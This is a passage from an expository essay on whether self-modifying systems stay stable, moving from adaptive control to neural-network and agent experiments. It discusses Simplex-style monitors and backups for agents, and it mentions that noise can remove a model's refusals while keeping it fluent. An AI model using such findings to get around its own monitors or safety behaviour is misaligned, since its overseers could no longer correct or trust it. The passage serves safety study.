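The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By 1980, control theorists had proved several adaptive controllers stable, but the proofs assumed that designers knew how many separate lags the machine's response contained. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues examined what happens when this assumption is slightly wrong.

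They simulated a controller built for a machine with a single lag, like a heavy wheel that takes time to change speed. The simulated machine also had a much faster response that the controller's design left out. In engineers' notation, its output y depends on the control signal u as

y = [2 / (s + 1)] × [229 / (s² + 30s + 229)] u

where the first factor is the lag the designers knew about and the second is the omitted part. For a slow signal of one radian per second, the omitted part changes the size of the response by less than half a percent. At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the known lag delays the signal by 86 degrees and the omitted part adds another 94. The total is 180 degrees, so the output moves in the opposite direction to the signal and a correction makes the error worse.

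The controller calculates its signal from the command r and the output y, using two gains that it adjusts as it runs:

u = k_r r + k_y y

The controller compares the system's output with the output of an ideal model. It changes each gain at a rate proportional to the difference between the two outputs, multiplied by the signal that the gain acts on. The gains started at k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, where the system was stable.

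| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable after a slow drift in k_y |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Unstable after the output had settled for a long time |

The drift comes from the rule for changing the gains. If the error contains a wave of size a, and the signal contains a wave of size c in step with it, their product averages ac/2. The gain then moves by ac/2 per unit of time for as long as the disturbance lasts, even though no better setting lies in that direction.

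The controller's gains can drift from safe values to dangerous ones while its steady output hardly changes. Under a constant command, the machine settles at the right level whenever 2k_r = 1 − 2k_y. Gains of k_r = 1.15 and k_y = −0.65 satisfy this, and so do k_r = 20.5 and k_y = −20. A machine with only the known lag would be stable with either pair. With the omitted part included, the system becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17, so the second pair makes it unstable.

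A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. If one disturbance destabilizes the system in ten minutes, a disturbance one-tenth as large takes about 17 hours, so a one-hour test would miss the problem.

They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. One objection is that a constant command gives the controller too little information to determine two gains. More varied commands at moderate frequencies would rule out most of the gain combinations that happen to give the right steady output.

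AI agents do not follow these equations, but an agent that keeps tuning itself could drift in a similar way. If it handles only short documents for a month, its results won't correct any drift in its settings for long documents. Its score could stay level until the first long document arrives. To catch the drift earlier, a tester would have to track the settings or keep testing abilities the agent has not used lately.

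### Limits on adaptation

Control engineers responded to such failures by restricting how far a controller can adjust itself. One method, called projection, sets a limit on the gains in advance. The controller adjusts its gains as usual until they get close to the limit. The method then scales down the part of each adjustment that would push them further outwards, and removes that part entirely once they reach the limit.

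In the counterexample, the designers could keep k_y between −10 and 0, because every fixed setting in that range is stable. But as rules A and B show, the stability of each fixed setting doesn't prove that the system stays stable while it moves between them. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, gives a proof for one class of machines, those that respond linearly and whose full internal state the controller can measure. It proves that with projection, every signal stays within finite bounds wherever the machine starts, as long as the ideal gains lie inside the limit and the dynamics left out of the model are weak enough.

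The proof requires the size of the largest permitted gains, multiplied by the strength of the omitted dynamics, to stay below a fixed value. Doubling the permitted gains therefore halves the maximum strength of omitted dynamics for which the proof holds, so designers need to know more about a system if they let it change itself more. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) calculates such limits for a simpler class of machines and demonstrates them on the Rohrs counterexample.

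Another method, sigma-modification, constantly pulls each gain towards zero so that it cannot drift indefinitely, but this also keeps the gain from reaching its ideal value. Suppose the ideal gain is 5, the controller corrects the gain at a rate equal to its distance from 5, and the pull is 0.1 times the current gain. The gain then settles at about 4.55. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) lists further drawbacks: the system can behave poorly while it settles, and the size of the remaining error depends on a quantity unavailable to the controller.

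Designers of AI agents could similarly limit how far a model's weights may move from a tested version. Control engineers can often calculate which gains are safe, but nobody can yet do this for the weights of a language model, where a small change in one direction may matter more than a large change in another. And staying within bounds guarantees only that signals remain finite, which is closer to viability than to good performance.

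### Thompson's evolved circuit

Projection keeps a system close to conditions its designers understand. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex did the opposite in an experiment he described in 1996. He let an evolutionary search design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, whose cells and connections can be rearranged by software. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 cells and no clock, the regular pulse that normally synchronises a digital circuit.

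The search tried each candidate on the real chip, kept the ones that separated the tones best, and mixed and mutated them to produce new candidates. After several thousand generations, it had a circuit that separated the tones almost perfectly. Some of the circuit's cells had no connecting path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. They seemed to influence their neighbours through physical effects that ordinary chip design ignores.

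The circuit worked over a range of about 10°C, roughly the range it was exposed to while evolving, and performed worse when Thompson loaded its design into another part of the same chip. About 100 further generations restored its performance there. Like the tuned forests of Carlson and Doyle, the circuit had no protection against changes that the search never included.

Thompson later scored each candidate circuit on several chips held at different temperatures, so that a design could succeed only if it worked on all of them. This widened the tested range, but only for the conditions he chose to vary.

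Software hides most physical differences between chips, so an agent's code will rarely depend on temperature. It can still depend on unintended features of its test environment, such as the order in which files appear or how quickly another program replies. The circuit's recovery within 100 generations supports the optimists, because it suggests that a system that breaks after a move may need only a little more adjustment. But that adjustment required a working score and an evolutionary search that ran outside the circuit and kept working when the circuit failed.

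### Learned optimisers outside their training range

An optimiser is the procedure that turns a neural network's errors into new weights. Most developers use a fixed formula such as Adam. A learned optimiser is a small neural network, which its developers train by having it train many other networks and adjusting it to improve the results. Its tested range is therefore the kinds and sizes of network, and the lengths of training run, that were used to train it.

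Metz and colleagues at Google built the best-known example, VeLO, in 2022. Training it took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). On problems similar to its training problems, VeLO often matched or beat hand-designed optimisers without tuning. Its results got worse on networks with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. Users also had to tell it the length of the run in advance. A 2023 evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, disputed its advantage over standard methods even on more ordinary problems.

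Long runs are hard because each update changes the network the next one has to improve. An optimiser with a slight bias may do no visible harm over 1,000 steps. If the bias makes the weights 0.01% larger at every step, they grow by about 10% over 1,000 steps but by a factor of about 22,000 over 100,000 steps.

Later work found ways to extend the range with less computing. In *µLO*, Thérien and colleagues rescaled the learned updates according to the width of the network, so that an update suited to a narrow network also suits a wide one. Their optimisers performed better on wider networks and on runs 25 times longer than those they were trained on. In *Celo*, Moudgil and colleagues (2025) trained an optimiser in about 24 hours on a single graphics processor and reported that it outperformed earlier learned optimisers on unfamiliar tasks. Its 2026 successor, *Celo2*, reports stable training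 of a language model with 1.3 billion weights, far larger than any model used to train the optimiser.

VeLO's limits were therefore not inherent to learned optimisers. The improvements came largely from better design, such as controlling the scale of updates, rather than from testing every possible size. All these optimisers stayed fixed while they trained other networks, so they show how a learning rule behaves outside its tested range, but not what happens when a system keeps rewriting that rule.

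### Loss of plasticity

A network trained with an ordinary, fixed optimiser can also lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks. In one test, each task was to distinguish a new pair of object types from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An earlier version of the work reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

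This differs from forgetting, because the accuracy is measured on the task the network has just practised. One cause is that some units, the network's small computing elements, become inactive. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If the weights shift so that the total is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and training no longer changes its incoming weights. The remaining units also tend to become more alike and their weights larger, which makes new learning harder.

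Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the least useful units. A new unit gets small random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network at first. It also can't be reset again for a while, because it would look useless before it had learned anything. At a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, a layer with 1,000 units gets one new unit every 100 steps. With this method, networks continued to learn over thousands of tasks.

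Whether it is better to reset individual weights or whole units depends on the network. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing Weights vs Units for Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks*, found that resetting weights worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalization, a step that rescales the signals within a layer. Language models generally use some form of normalization, so a reset method that worked on simpler networks may need changes before it works on them.

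Language models show a related problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a one-billion-weight model saved at different stages of its initial training. After the same kind of further training to follow instructions, the version initially trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any later change as initial training continues.

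These results mean that when a system updates its own weights, a good current score is weak evidence that the next update will work. The paired tests described earlier would miss a loss of the ability to learn, because they compare only what two versions can do now. A tester could give both versions the same new task and the same amount of training, then compare how much each improves. An agent that edits only its prompts and code, and not its model's weights, avoids this failure.

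### Backup controllers and checked variants

The X-15 had a way to turn off its adaptive controller, but the pilot had to do it. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an automatic version, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A complicated controller normally runs the machine, but a monitor switches to a simple one that engineers have checked thoroughly before the machine reaches a state it could not recover from.

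The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose the backup can recover from any error up to 10 units, the monitor checks once per second, and the main controller can add at most 2 units of error in a second. The monitor then has to switch once the error exceeds 8, because if it waited until 9, the error could reach 11 before the next check. It should also wait before handing control back, since repeated switching can cause instability even when both controllers work well.

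This arrangement requires no proof about the complicated main controller, which can rewrite itself freely as long as its edits can't reach the backup, the monitor or the sensors they share. The backup must also remain compatible with the rest of the system. If the main controller changes its sensor readings from feet to metres, an unchanged backup will misread every altitude.

A system can also be restricted to switching among variants that engineers have already checked. In the earlier example of ten components with five settings each, one-at-a-time testing covered 41 combinations, and the system could switch among these. That allows 41 × 40 = 1,640 possible switches, and tests that start each combination afresh check none of them. Suppose one version of a program stores its queue of jobs with the newest first and another with the oldest first. Each works alone, but switching while jobs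 are waiting reverses their order. Letting each version finish its queue before a switch removes this fault but delays the switch. The restriction also limits improvement to variants that somebody has already thought of.

For AI agents, the simplest backup is an earlier working version. Restoring its files is easy but doesn't recall an email or recover money the agent has spent. A Simplex-style monitor would have to intervene before the agent took such actions, and it would need a way to identify which states the older version can recover from. Engineers can work this out for an aircraft from its speed, altitude and attitude. An agent that works with people, accounts and other software has no comparable short list of measurements, so its backup protects best against failures that leave the outside world unchanged.

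## Experiments in which researchers alter programs and neural networks

A self-adjusting controller makes only the changes its own rules lead to, so its record covers few of the possible changes. Researchers can test far more by altering a working program or network themselves and measuring what still works. Unlike self-modifications, these changes come from outside the system, and most are random or deliberately damaging.

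### Random changes to program code

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured how often a random change to a program leaves all its test results the same. Their 22 programs ranged from short sorting routines to grep, a widely used text-search tool. They made at least 600 versions of each program, each by deleting a statement, copying one to another place or swapping two. They changed only code that the tests ran, since changes elsewhere could not affect the results.

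On average, 36.8% of the program versions with a single small change passed every test, and the share was at least 21.2% for every program. The results were similar for source code and for the lower-level instructions that a compiler produces from it.

Weak tests could explain some of this, because they let broken programs pass. The share of changes that passed was 43.7% for everyday programs, whose tests ran only about 38% of the code on average. It was 29.8% for a group of programs with up to 13,000 tests each, and 26.7% for sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction. Better tests caught more of the changes, but about a quarter still passed. The choice of tests can also matter a great deal for an individual program. For oggenc, an audio encoder, 22% of the low-level changes passed one set of tests and 72% passed another.

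Schulte and colleagues also tested whether altered versions of bubble sort, a simple sorting program, would compile and run without crashing. The program did so after 84.8% of the changes, but it passed the real tests after only about 27% of them. More than half of the changes therefore produced a program that ran to the end but gave wrong answers. In the terms used earlier, these programs remained viable but lost their task performance.

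### What passing the tests leaves open

An altered program that passes its tests may still behave differently from the original. Schulte and colleagues checked by hand 35 altered versions of bubble sort that had passed their tests, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spaces or line breaks, ten handled internal values differently without affecting the result, and six did unnecessary extra work. These differences don't matter to a person reading the sorted list, but different spacing could break another program that reads it.

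Larger programs have more behaviour that no test covers. In another experiment, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, then generated 5,000 changed versions of each that still passed the original tests. In eight programs, at least one version repaired a planted bug, even though the search did not use tests for those bugs. Most of the repairs changed code far from the bug and worked around it. Only about 200 of the 55,000 versions repaired a bug, but they show that programs with identical test results can behave differently elsewhere, so a random change could just as well introduce an untested fault as remove one.

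Programs can also keep working as changes accumulate. Starting from a low-level version of insertion sort, Schulte and colleagues made random changes one after another and kept only those that passed the tests. After 250 accepted changes, the programs still passed and tolerated further changes better than the original did. This was partly because they contained more useless instructions, which are harmless to alter, but a small improvement remained when the programs were not allowed to grow.

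Testing after each step was essential. About 26% of random changes to this program were harmless. If the changes were independent, the chance that ten made at once would all be harmless is about one in 700,000. An editor that tests each change and discards the failures needs only about 40 attempts to find ten harmless changes. This supports the optimists' case for trial and error, if the tests cover everything that matters.

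### Why many disturbances never reach the output

A change affects a program's output only if the changed code runs, alters some value, and the altered value carries through to the output. Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders over $50, and a faulty edit adds $5 to every total when the program checks this rule. The error makes no difference to an $80 order, which qualifies either way, but a $48 order is counted as $53 and gets free delivery by mistake.

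The computer scientist William Langdon and his colleagues attribute this tolerance to lost information. A comparison, a rounding step or a maximum turns many different inputs into the same output, which erases the differences between them. A disturbance deep inside nested code must pass through many such steps to reach the output. If each of ten steps let a disturbance through 80% of the time, only about 11% would reach the output.

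However, programs may survive random changes more easily than programmers' mistakes. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) examined 386 real bugs and random changes to the same programs. Within single methods (the small units that make up a Java program), some of the random changes altered a value without affecting the output, but none of the real bugs did. Programmers' fixes often changed the returned value directly, or changed something that later code could not cancel out. All the real bugs studied had been noticed and fixed, so bugs that don't affect the output were less likely to be included.

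An agent that edits its own code is trying to change what the code does, so its edits should affect the output more often than random edits do. Its tests will then catch more of its mistakes. Errors that don't affect the output during testing remain in the code until an input outside the tests exposes them.

### Removing and swapping layers

Neural networks tolerate some surprisingly large changes. A language model consists of a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, that process a signal in turn. Most modern networks have residual connections, which means that each layer adds its result to the signal instead of replacing it:

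new signal = old signal + layer's contribution

In a network with residual connections, removing a layer that contributes 3% of the signal's size leaves most of the signal intact, so the next layer receives something close to what it received in training. Without those connections, the next layer would receive the output of an earlier stage of processing, which it was never trained on.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites a 2016 experiment in which image networks with residual connections kept working after a layer was removed, while networks without them did not. The paper reports the same test on a language model. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other single layer barely changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text.

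*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) removed layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models. Removing or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in the four Pythia models. The middle layers tolerated both kinds of change, and swapping did less harm than removal. The first layer probably matters so much because every later layer depends on how the first one encodes the text.

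More recent work shows that the damage from removing a layer depends on which layer researchers choose and how they choose it. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared several methods for choosing which layers to remove from Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers. One method, based on how similar the layers' internal signals are, removed layer 7 and raised perplexity by 9.6%. Another, based on how little the predictions change when layers are swapped, removed layer 17 and raised perplexity by only 2.5%. When each method removed three layers, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%.

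Garcia also tried overwriting one layer with a copy of another. On Qwen3-8B, overwriting predicted which layers were safe to remove much less accurately than swapping did, but on Llama-3.1-8B the two methods did equally well. An editor therefore cannot assume that a layer is safe to delete just because it is safe to move, or that a result from one model holds for another.

### Compensation inside networks

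Some networks appear to repair themselves. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer (a layer that combines information from different words) and found that another layer partly made up for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which trains it to work without them. Disabling a layer usually affected only a few later ones, so the layers are fairly close to Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

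*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation in many later layers of different models, but described it as imperfect and noisy. The amount varied between attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation, in which nothing responds to the damage at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal for the answer. They then weakened and reversed this signal in steps and measured how the contributions of later parts of the network changed. For most parts, the contribution followed a straight line:

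E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The model's weights determine γ. Where γ is negative, the part opposes the main signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

For example, suppose the main neuron adds 10 points to the correct answer, other parts add 5, and a counterweight with γ = −3 and no contribution of its own subtracts 3, for a total of 12. Removing the main neuron also brings the counterweight's contribution to zero, so the total falls by 7 points, to 5. Without the counterweight, the total would have fallen by 10 points, from 15 to the same 5. The counterweight makes the fall smaller only by lowering the starting total, although the result looks as if something had repaired 3 points of the damage.

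The straight line predicted the results at intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9% of the total range. A spare part that switched on after damage would instead produce a jump, because it would contribute nothing until the signal fell below some level. The line holds only between normal strength and full reversal, beyond which the response levels off. Of the 81 parts tested, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues had selected parts that produced words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion may be different elsewhere in the network.

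If this explanation holds more generally, apparent self-repair gives a self-modifying system little protection. It also makes removing a component a misleading test of its importance, because the score can drop by less than the component contributed.

### Single weights that can ruin a model

Networks that keep working after losing a whole layer can fail when researchers change a single weight. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) multiplied one of the 13 billion weights in LLaMA2-13B by ten, which raised the model's perplexity to about 4,363. Multiplying the weight by four was enough to make the model write nonsense. Altering two other weights of the same type had no noticeable effect.

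Yu and colleagues later named such numbers super weights and found them by looking for unusually large signals inside the network. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the super weights of five models to zero and measured perplexity and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions on which guessing gets about 25% right.

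| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, although its ability to predict text had collapsed. The test counted whichever of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability as its choice, so the model didn't have to write anything. A system that accepted changes based only on multiple-choice tests could keep a version that no longer produces usable text.

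Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because size alone is a poor way to find them. The method based on large internal signals might have identified different weights.

The network is this fragile because a few of its internal signals are far larger than the rest. If a layer adds up 1,000 terms of size 1 with random signs, the total is typically about 32, and deleting one term changes it by 1, or about 3%. But if one weight is 58 times larger than the others and the signal it multiplies is 100 times larger, their product is 5,800, and deleting that term reduces the total from about 5,800 to about 32. The later layers have only received the large total. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest signals in all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues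 tried, so the network seems to rely on these signals whatever the text is about.

Training only a model's most important weights can damage it. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to about 25%. The models fit the training data better but predicted other text much worse. When the researchers instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B, accuracy rose from about 61% to 64%.

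Results were better with LoRA, a common training method that makes small, coordinated changes across whole weight matrices (the tables of numbers in which a layer stores its weights). LoRA also left the super weights unchanged, because they were in other matrices. A self-modifying system with a reliable way to find super weights could therefore treat them as crystalline parts and lock them, apparently with little effect on what it can learn.

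### How much noise a network tolerates

Researchers can measure tolerance more systematically by adding gradually increasing amounts of random noise to every weight. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this with several models in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights, on a test of writing short programs.

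| Typical change to each weight | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.0055 | 0.11 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

As the noise increases, the score hardly changes at first, declines slowly, and then collapses. Doubling the noise from 0.0015 to 0.003 lowers the score by six points, and doubling it again eliminates the remaining 80. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. Basins were wider in larger models. The smallest model tested, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin, and the basin of a 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B.

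Whether the decline looks sudden also depends on the measurement. When Chen and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to correct text, it fell smoothly. A likely reason for the difference is that a model usually writes the token with the highest score, so noise changes its choice only when it puts another token ahead. Suppose the right token leads by 2 points and noise typically shifts this lead by 0.5 points. The model then writes the wrong token about three times in 100,000, and an answer that needs 200 correct tokens in a row succeeds 99% of the time. If the noise doubles, the model writes the wrong token 2.3% of the time, and the answer succeeds only 1% of the time.

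This cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found that models inside the basin often worded their answers differently and still got them right. But it suggests that a tester who records the probability of correct answers, as well as their number, may see a model approaching the edge of its basin before its score drops.

The direction of a change matters more than its size. Random noise that shifts each of Qwen2.5-7B's seven billion weights by about 0.003 has a total length of about 250, but it lowers the model's coding score by only a tenth. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful directions instead, the models lost all their abilities at the smallest distance tested. Setting two super weights in OLMo-1B to zero also ruins that model. None of its weights is larger than 0.83, so this change has a length of at most 1.2, about 200 times shorter than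 the random noise.

Ordinary training moves a model in directions between these extremes. Noise in most directions neither helps nor does much damage, so a network can be robust to random changes but fragile to particular ones. An editor that follows a faulty goal does not choose directions at random, so a network's tolerance of noise is weak evidence that the editor's changes are safe.

Some of a model's abilities can also tolerate more change than others. In Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model, refusal of harmful requests was about as resistant to noise as basic language ability. In a Mistral model it was considerably less resistant, so a change could remove that model's refusals while leaving it fluent and knowledgeable.

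Chen and colleagues turned the basin into a guarantee that covers all directions. It applies to a model that adds fresh noise of size σ to its weights whenever it runs. If such a model has an average score of p, and an edit moves its weights by a total distance d, the new average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in Fisher's model. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, an edit of length 0.003 leaves a guaranteed score of 0.61, and one of length 0.006 leaves only 0.24. Changing every weight in a seven-billion-weight model by just 0.00001 is already an edit of length 0.84, for which the guarantee is practically zero. The formula is correct, but it protects against edits far smaller than most training would make.

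It may be possible to widen the basin in advance. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model with 127 million weights while constantly adding noise to them. The model then withstood more noise and lost less of its earlier ability when they trained it on new data. Like Thompson's use of several chips, this training exposes the system to the kind of disturbance it will later meet. The model is too small to show whether the method works as well at the scale of current models.

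Chen and colleagues also report that basins widen as initial training continues. Springer and colleagues, however, found that longer initial training made a model more sensitive to later changes. The two groups used different models and measurements, so the effect of longer training on tolerance remains unclear.

### Whether random changes find real improvements

*Neural Thickets* tested 500 random changes, of about 0.005 per weight, on seven tasks. The changes that helped large models were mostly specialized. A change that improved a model's mathematics often made it worse at chemistry or story writing, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. A test on one task would therefore accept many changes that harm performance on others.

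The paper's explanation is that varied training leaves a model's weights close to many other settings that each do well on particular tasks. In a small demonstration, a network learned to continue simple curves. After it was trained on many types of curve, random changes to its weights produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new curve well. When it was trained only on straight lines, the changes produced little variety. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* similarly argues that random search succeeds when the region of weights that produces a behaviour is wide enough to hit by chance.

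Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, dispute that specialists near the original weights are needed. They left the model unchanged and added a fixed random number to the score of each possible next token. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as adding noise to all the weights. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers, selecting the best-scoring versions and combining their answers by vote.

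Voting alone can raise accuracy a lot without improving any single version of a model. If 51 versions each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Real versions share many mistakes, so the benefit is smaller in practice. *Neural Thickets* used this kind of vote, usually among 50 versions, and attributes some of its gains to better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

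Dufour and colleagues offer the simpler explanation for the reasoning tasks, since their method gets the gains without changing the weights. Their result weakens the case that a self-modifying system could easily find lasting improvements by making random changes to its weights and keeping the best one, but it doesn't affect the evidence that large models tolerate random changes.

### Repeated edits that add up to collapse

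Self-modifying systems rarely stop after one change, so the most relevant experiments make repeated changes. Many use knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a language model, such as the name of a company's director. The editing method calculates a small change to one or a few weight matrices so that the model gives the new answer. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) warned that even a few such edits could make a model collapse.

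One of the clearest failures came from using an editor outside its tested range. MEND is a small network that learns to write edits for a particular model. *VLKEB* (2024) used it to make successive edits to models that process both images and text. One model stopped producing valid numbers after about 14 edits, another after about 20 and a third after 50. MEND had learned to edit the original weights, so its changes became less accurate as each edit moved the model further from them. Eventually the model could no longer run, which is a loss of viability.

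Editing methods that use a formula instead of a trained network last longer but can also cause collapse. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports how the norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their overall size, changed over as many as 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B. The norm grew to more than ten times its original value with a method called MEMIT and doubled with a newer one, AlphaEdit. It rose with every edit, while the norms of the unedited matrices stayed the same.

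Small edits can produce such growth if they point in similar directions. Suppose each edit has 1% of the original matrix's norm. If 10,000 edits point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, and the norm rises by about 41%. If they all point in the same direction as the original matrix, the norm becomes 101 times as large. A limit on the total distance from the original weights would distinguish these cases, but a limit on the size of each edit would not, because each edit is equally small and harmless in both.

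*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found the same growth with several editing methods and with ordinary training restricted to a few layers. It also found that as the edited matrices grew, the signals after the edited layers steadily shrank. Unedited layers therefore received signals outside their usual range, and the paper links this growing imbalance to the eventual collapse.

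Researchers disagree about whether norm growth is the main cause. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including that edits make a matrix stretch some signals far more than others, and that one popular method, ROME, represents the same fact in two inconsistent ways. These explanations could all be partly right.

How well a model withstands repeated edits depends heavily on the editing method. *UniEdit* (2025) compared several methods on three models and found that ROME deteriorated most as edits accumulated. AlphaEdit held up much better because it restricts each edit to directions that should leave existing knowledge alone. The most durable methods, SERAC and GRACE, keep edits in a separate store and look them up when a question calls for them. GRACE's results barely changed even after many edits, but largely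 because each edit had so little effect. It rarely applied a new fact to a reworded question.

Changing a model's weights does not always cause collapse. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) presents new facts within stories and trains the model to reason with them, in five successive batches. Performance on earlier batches fell modestly rather than collapsing, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall. This shows that a better method can delay the damage, but not that it can prevent it indefinitely, since five rounds are far fewer than the thousands of separate edits in the norm experiments.

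Testers can get early warning of a collapse by tracking the size of the edited matrices and the model's perplexity on ordinary text, as well as checking whether each new edit worked.

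## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that rewrites its own code should improve it more often than random changes would. Two early programs showed that the size of this advantage depends on which part the agent edits and how well it understands the code.

### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM looked for new mathematical concepts by making small changes to short functions in the programming language Lisp. For example, a function can test whether two lists are identical by comparing their first items and then applying itself to the rest. If an edit deletes the comparison of the first items, the function instead tests whether the lists have the same length. Although the edit was blind, it produced a useful concept that is a step towards the idea of number.

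*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) attributes the high rate of useful results from Lenat's program AM to a deep relationship between Lisp and mathematics. Typical edits to Lisp code, such as removing an argument or substituting one function for another, tend to be meaningful operations on mathematical concepts. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, tried the same edits on heuristics, the rules of thumb that told it where to look next. These were large lumps of Lisp code with no such relationship to their subject, and the edited versions were almost always useless or worse. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) concludes that the choice of representation was crucial.

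Lenat's remedy was a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. For example, while designing fleets for a war game, Eurisko found that a ship should not carry too many of any weapon that has no chance of hitting at some range. If the range and the number of weapons have their own slots, changing either one gives another sensible rule about fleets. Changing an arbitrary symbol in a page of code would probably break the rule. Lenat reports that edits in the new language usually produced meaningful variants again.

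Eurisko's fleets won the game's national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. The journalist George Johnson quotes Lenat as saying that the changes to the fleets were random at first, until patterns emerged, such as the value of more armour. A bad fleet did no lasting damage because it only lost a simulated battle.

Edits to Eurisko's control code went much worse. Lenat had stored the loop that chose its tasks in an editable form so that the program could improve it, but he writes that letting it do so "always resulted in bugs". He blames the program's limited knowledge of programming and learning. But the editable form was useful for monitoring. Each rule had a preliminary test meant to save time on a slower full test, but Eurisko's records often revealed new rules whose preliminary test was the slower one.

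Lenat's explanation of AM's success is plausible, but nobody tested it properly. In October 1987, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that researchers had run no follow-up studies to find out why AM succeeded or failed. Haase (1987) writes in *Discovery Systems* that AM's early promise came to nothing.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models can read a program and write a sensible change to it, which AM and Eurisko could not. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced a system that uses them to improve coding agents, replacing the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analysed the public logs of six of its runs. Each round has six steps:

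1. The system picks a parent from its archive, which at first contains a single coding agent.
2. It picks something for the parent to improve, usually a task chosen at random from those the parent failed.
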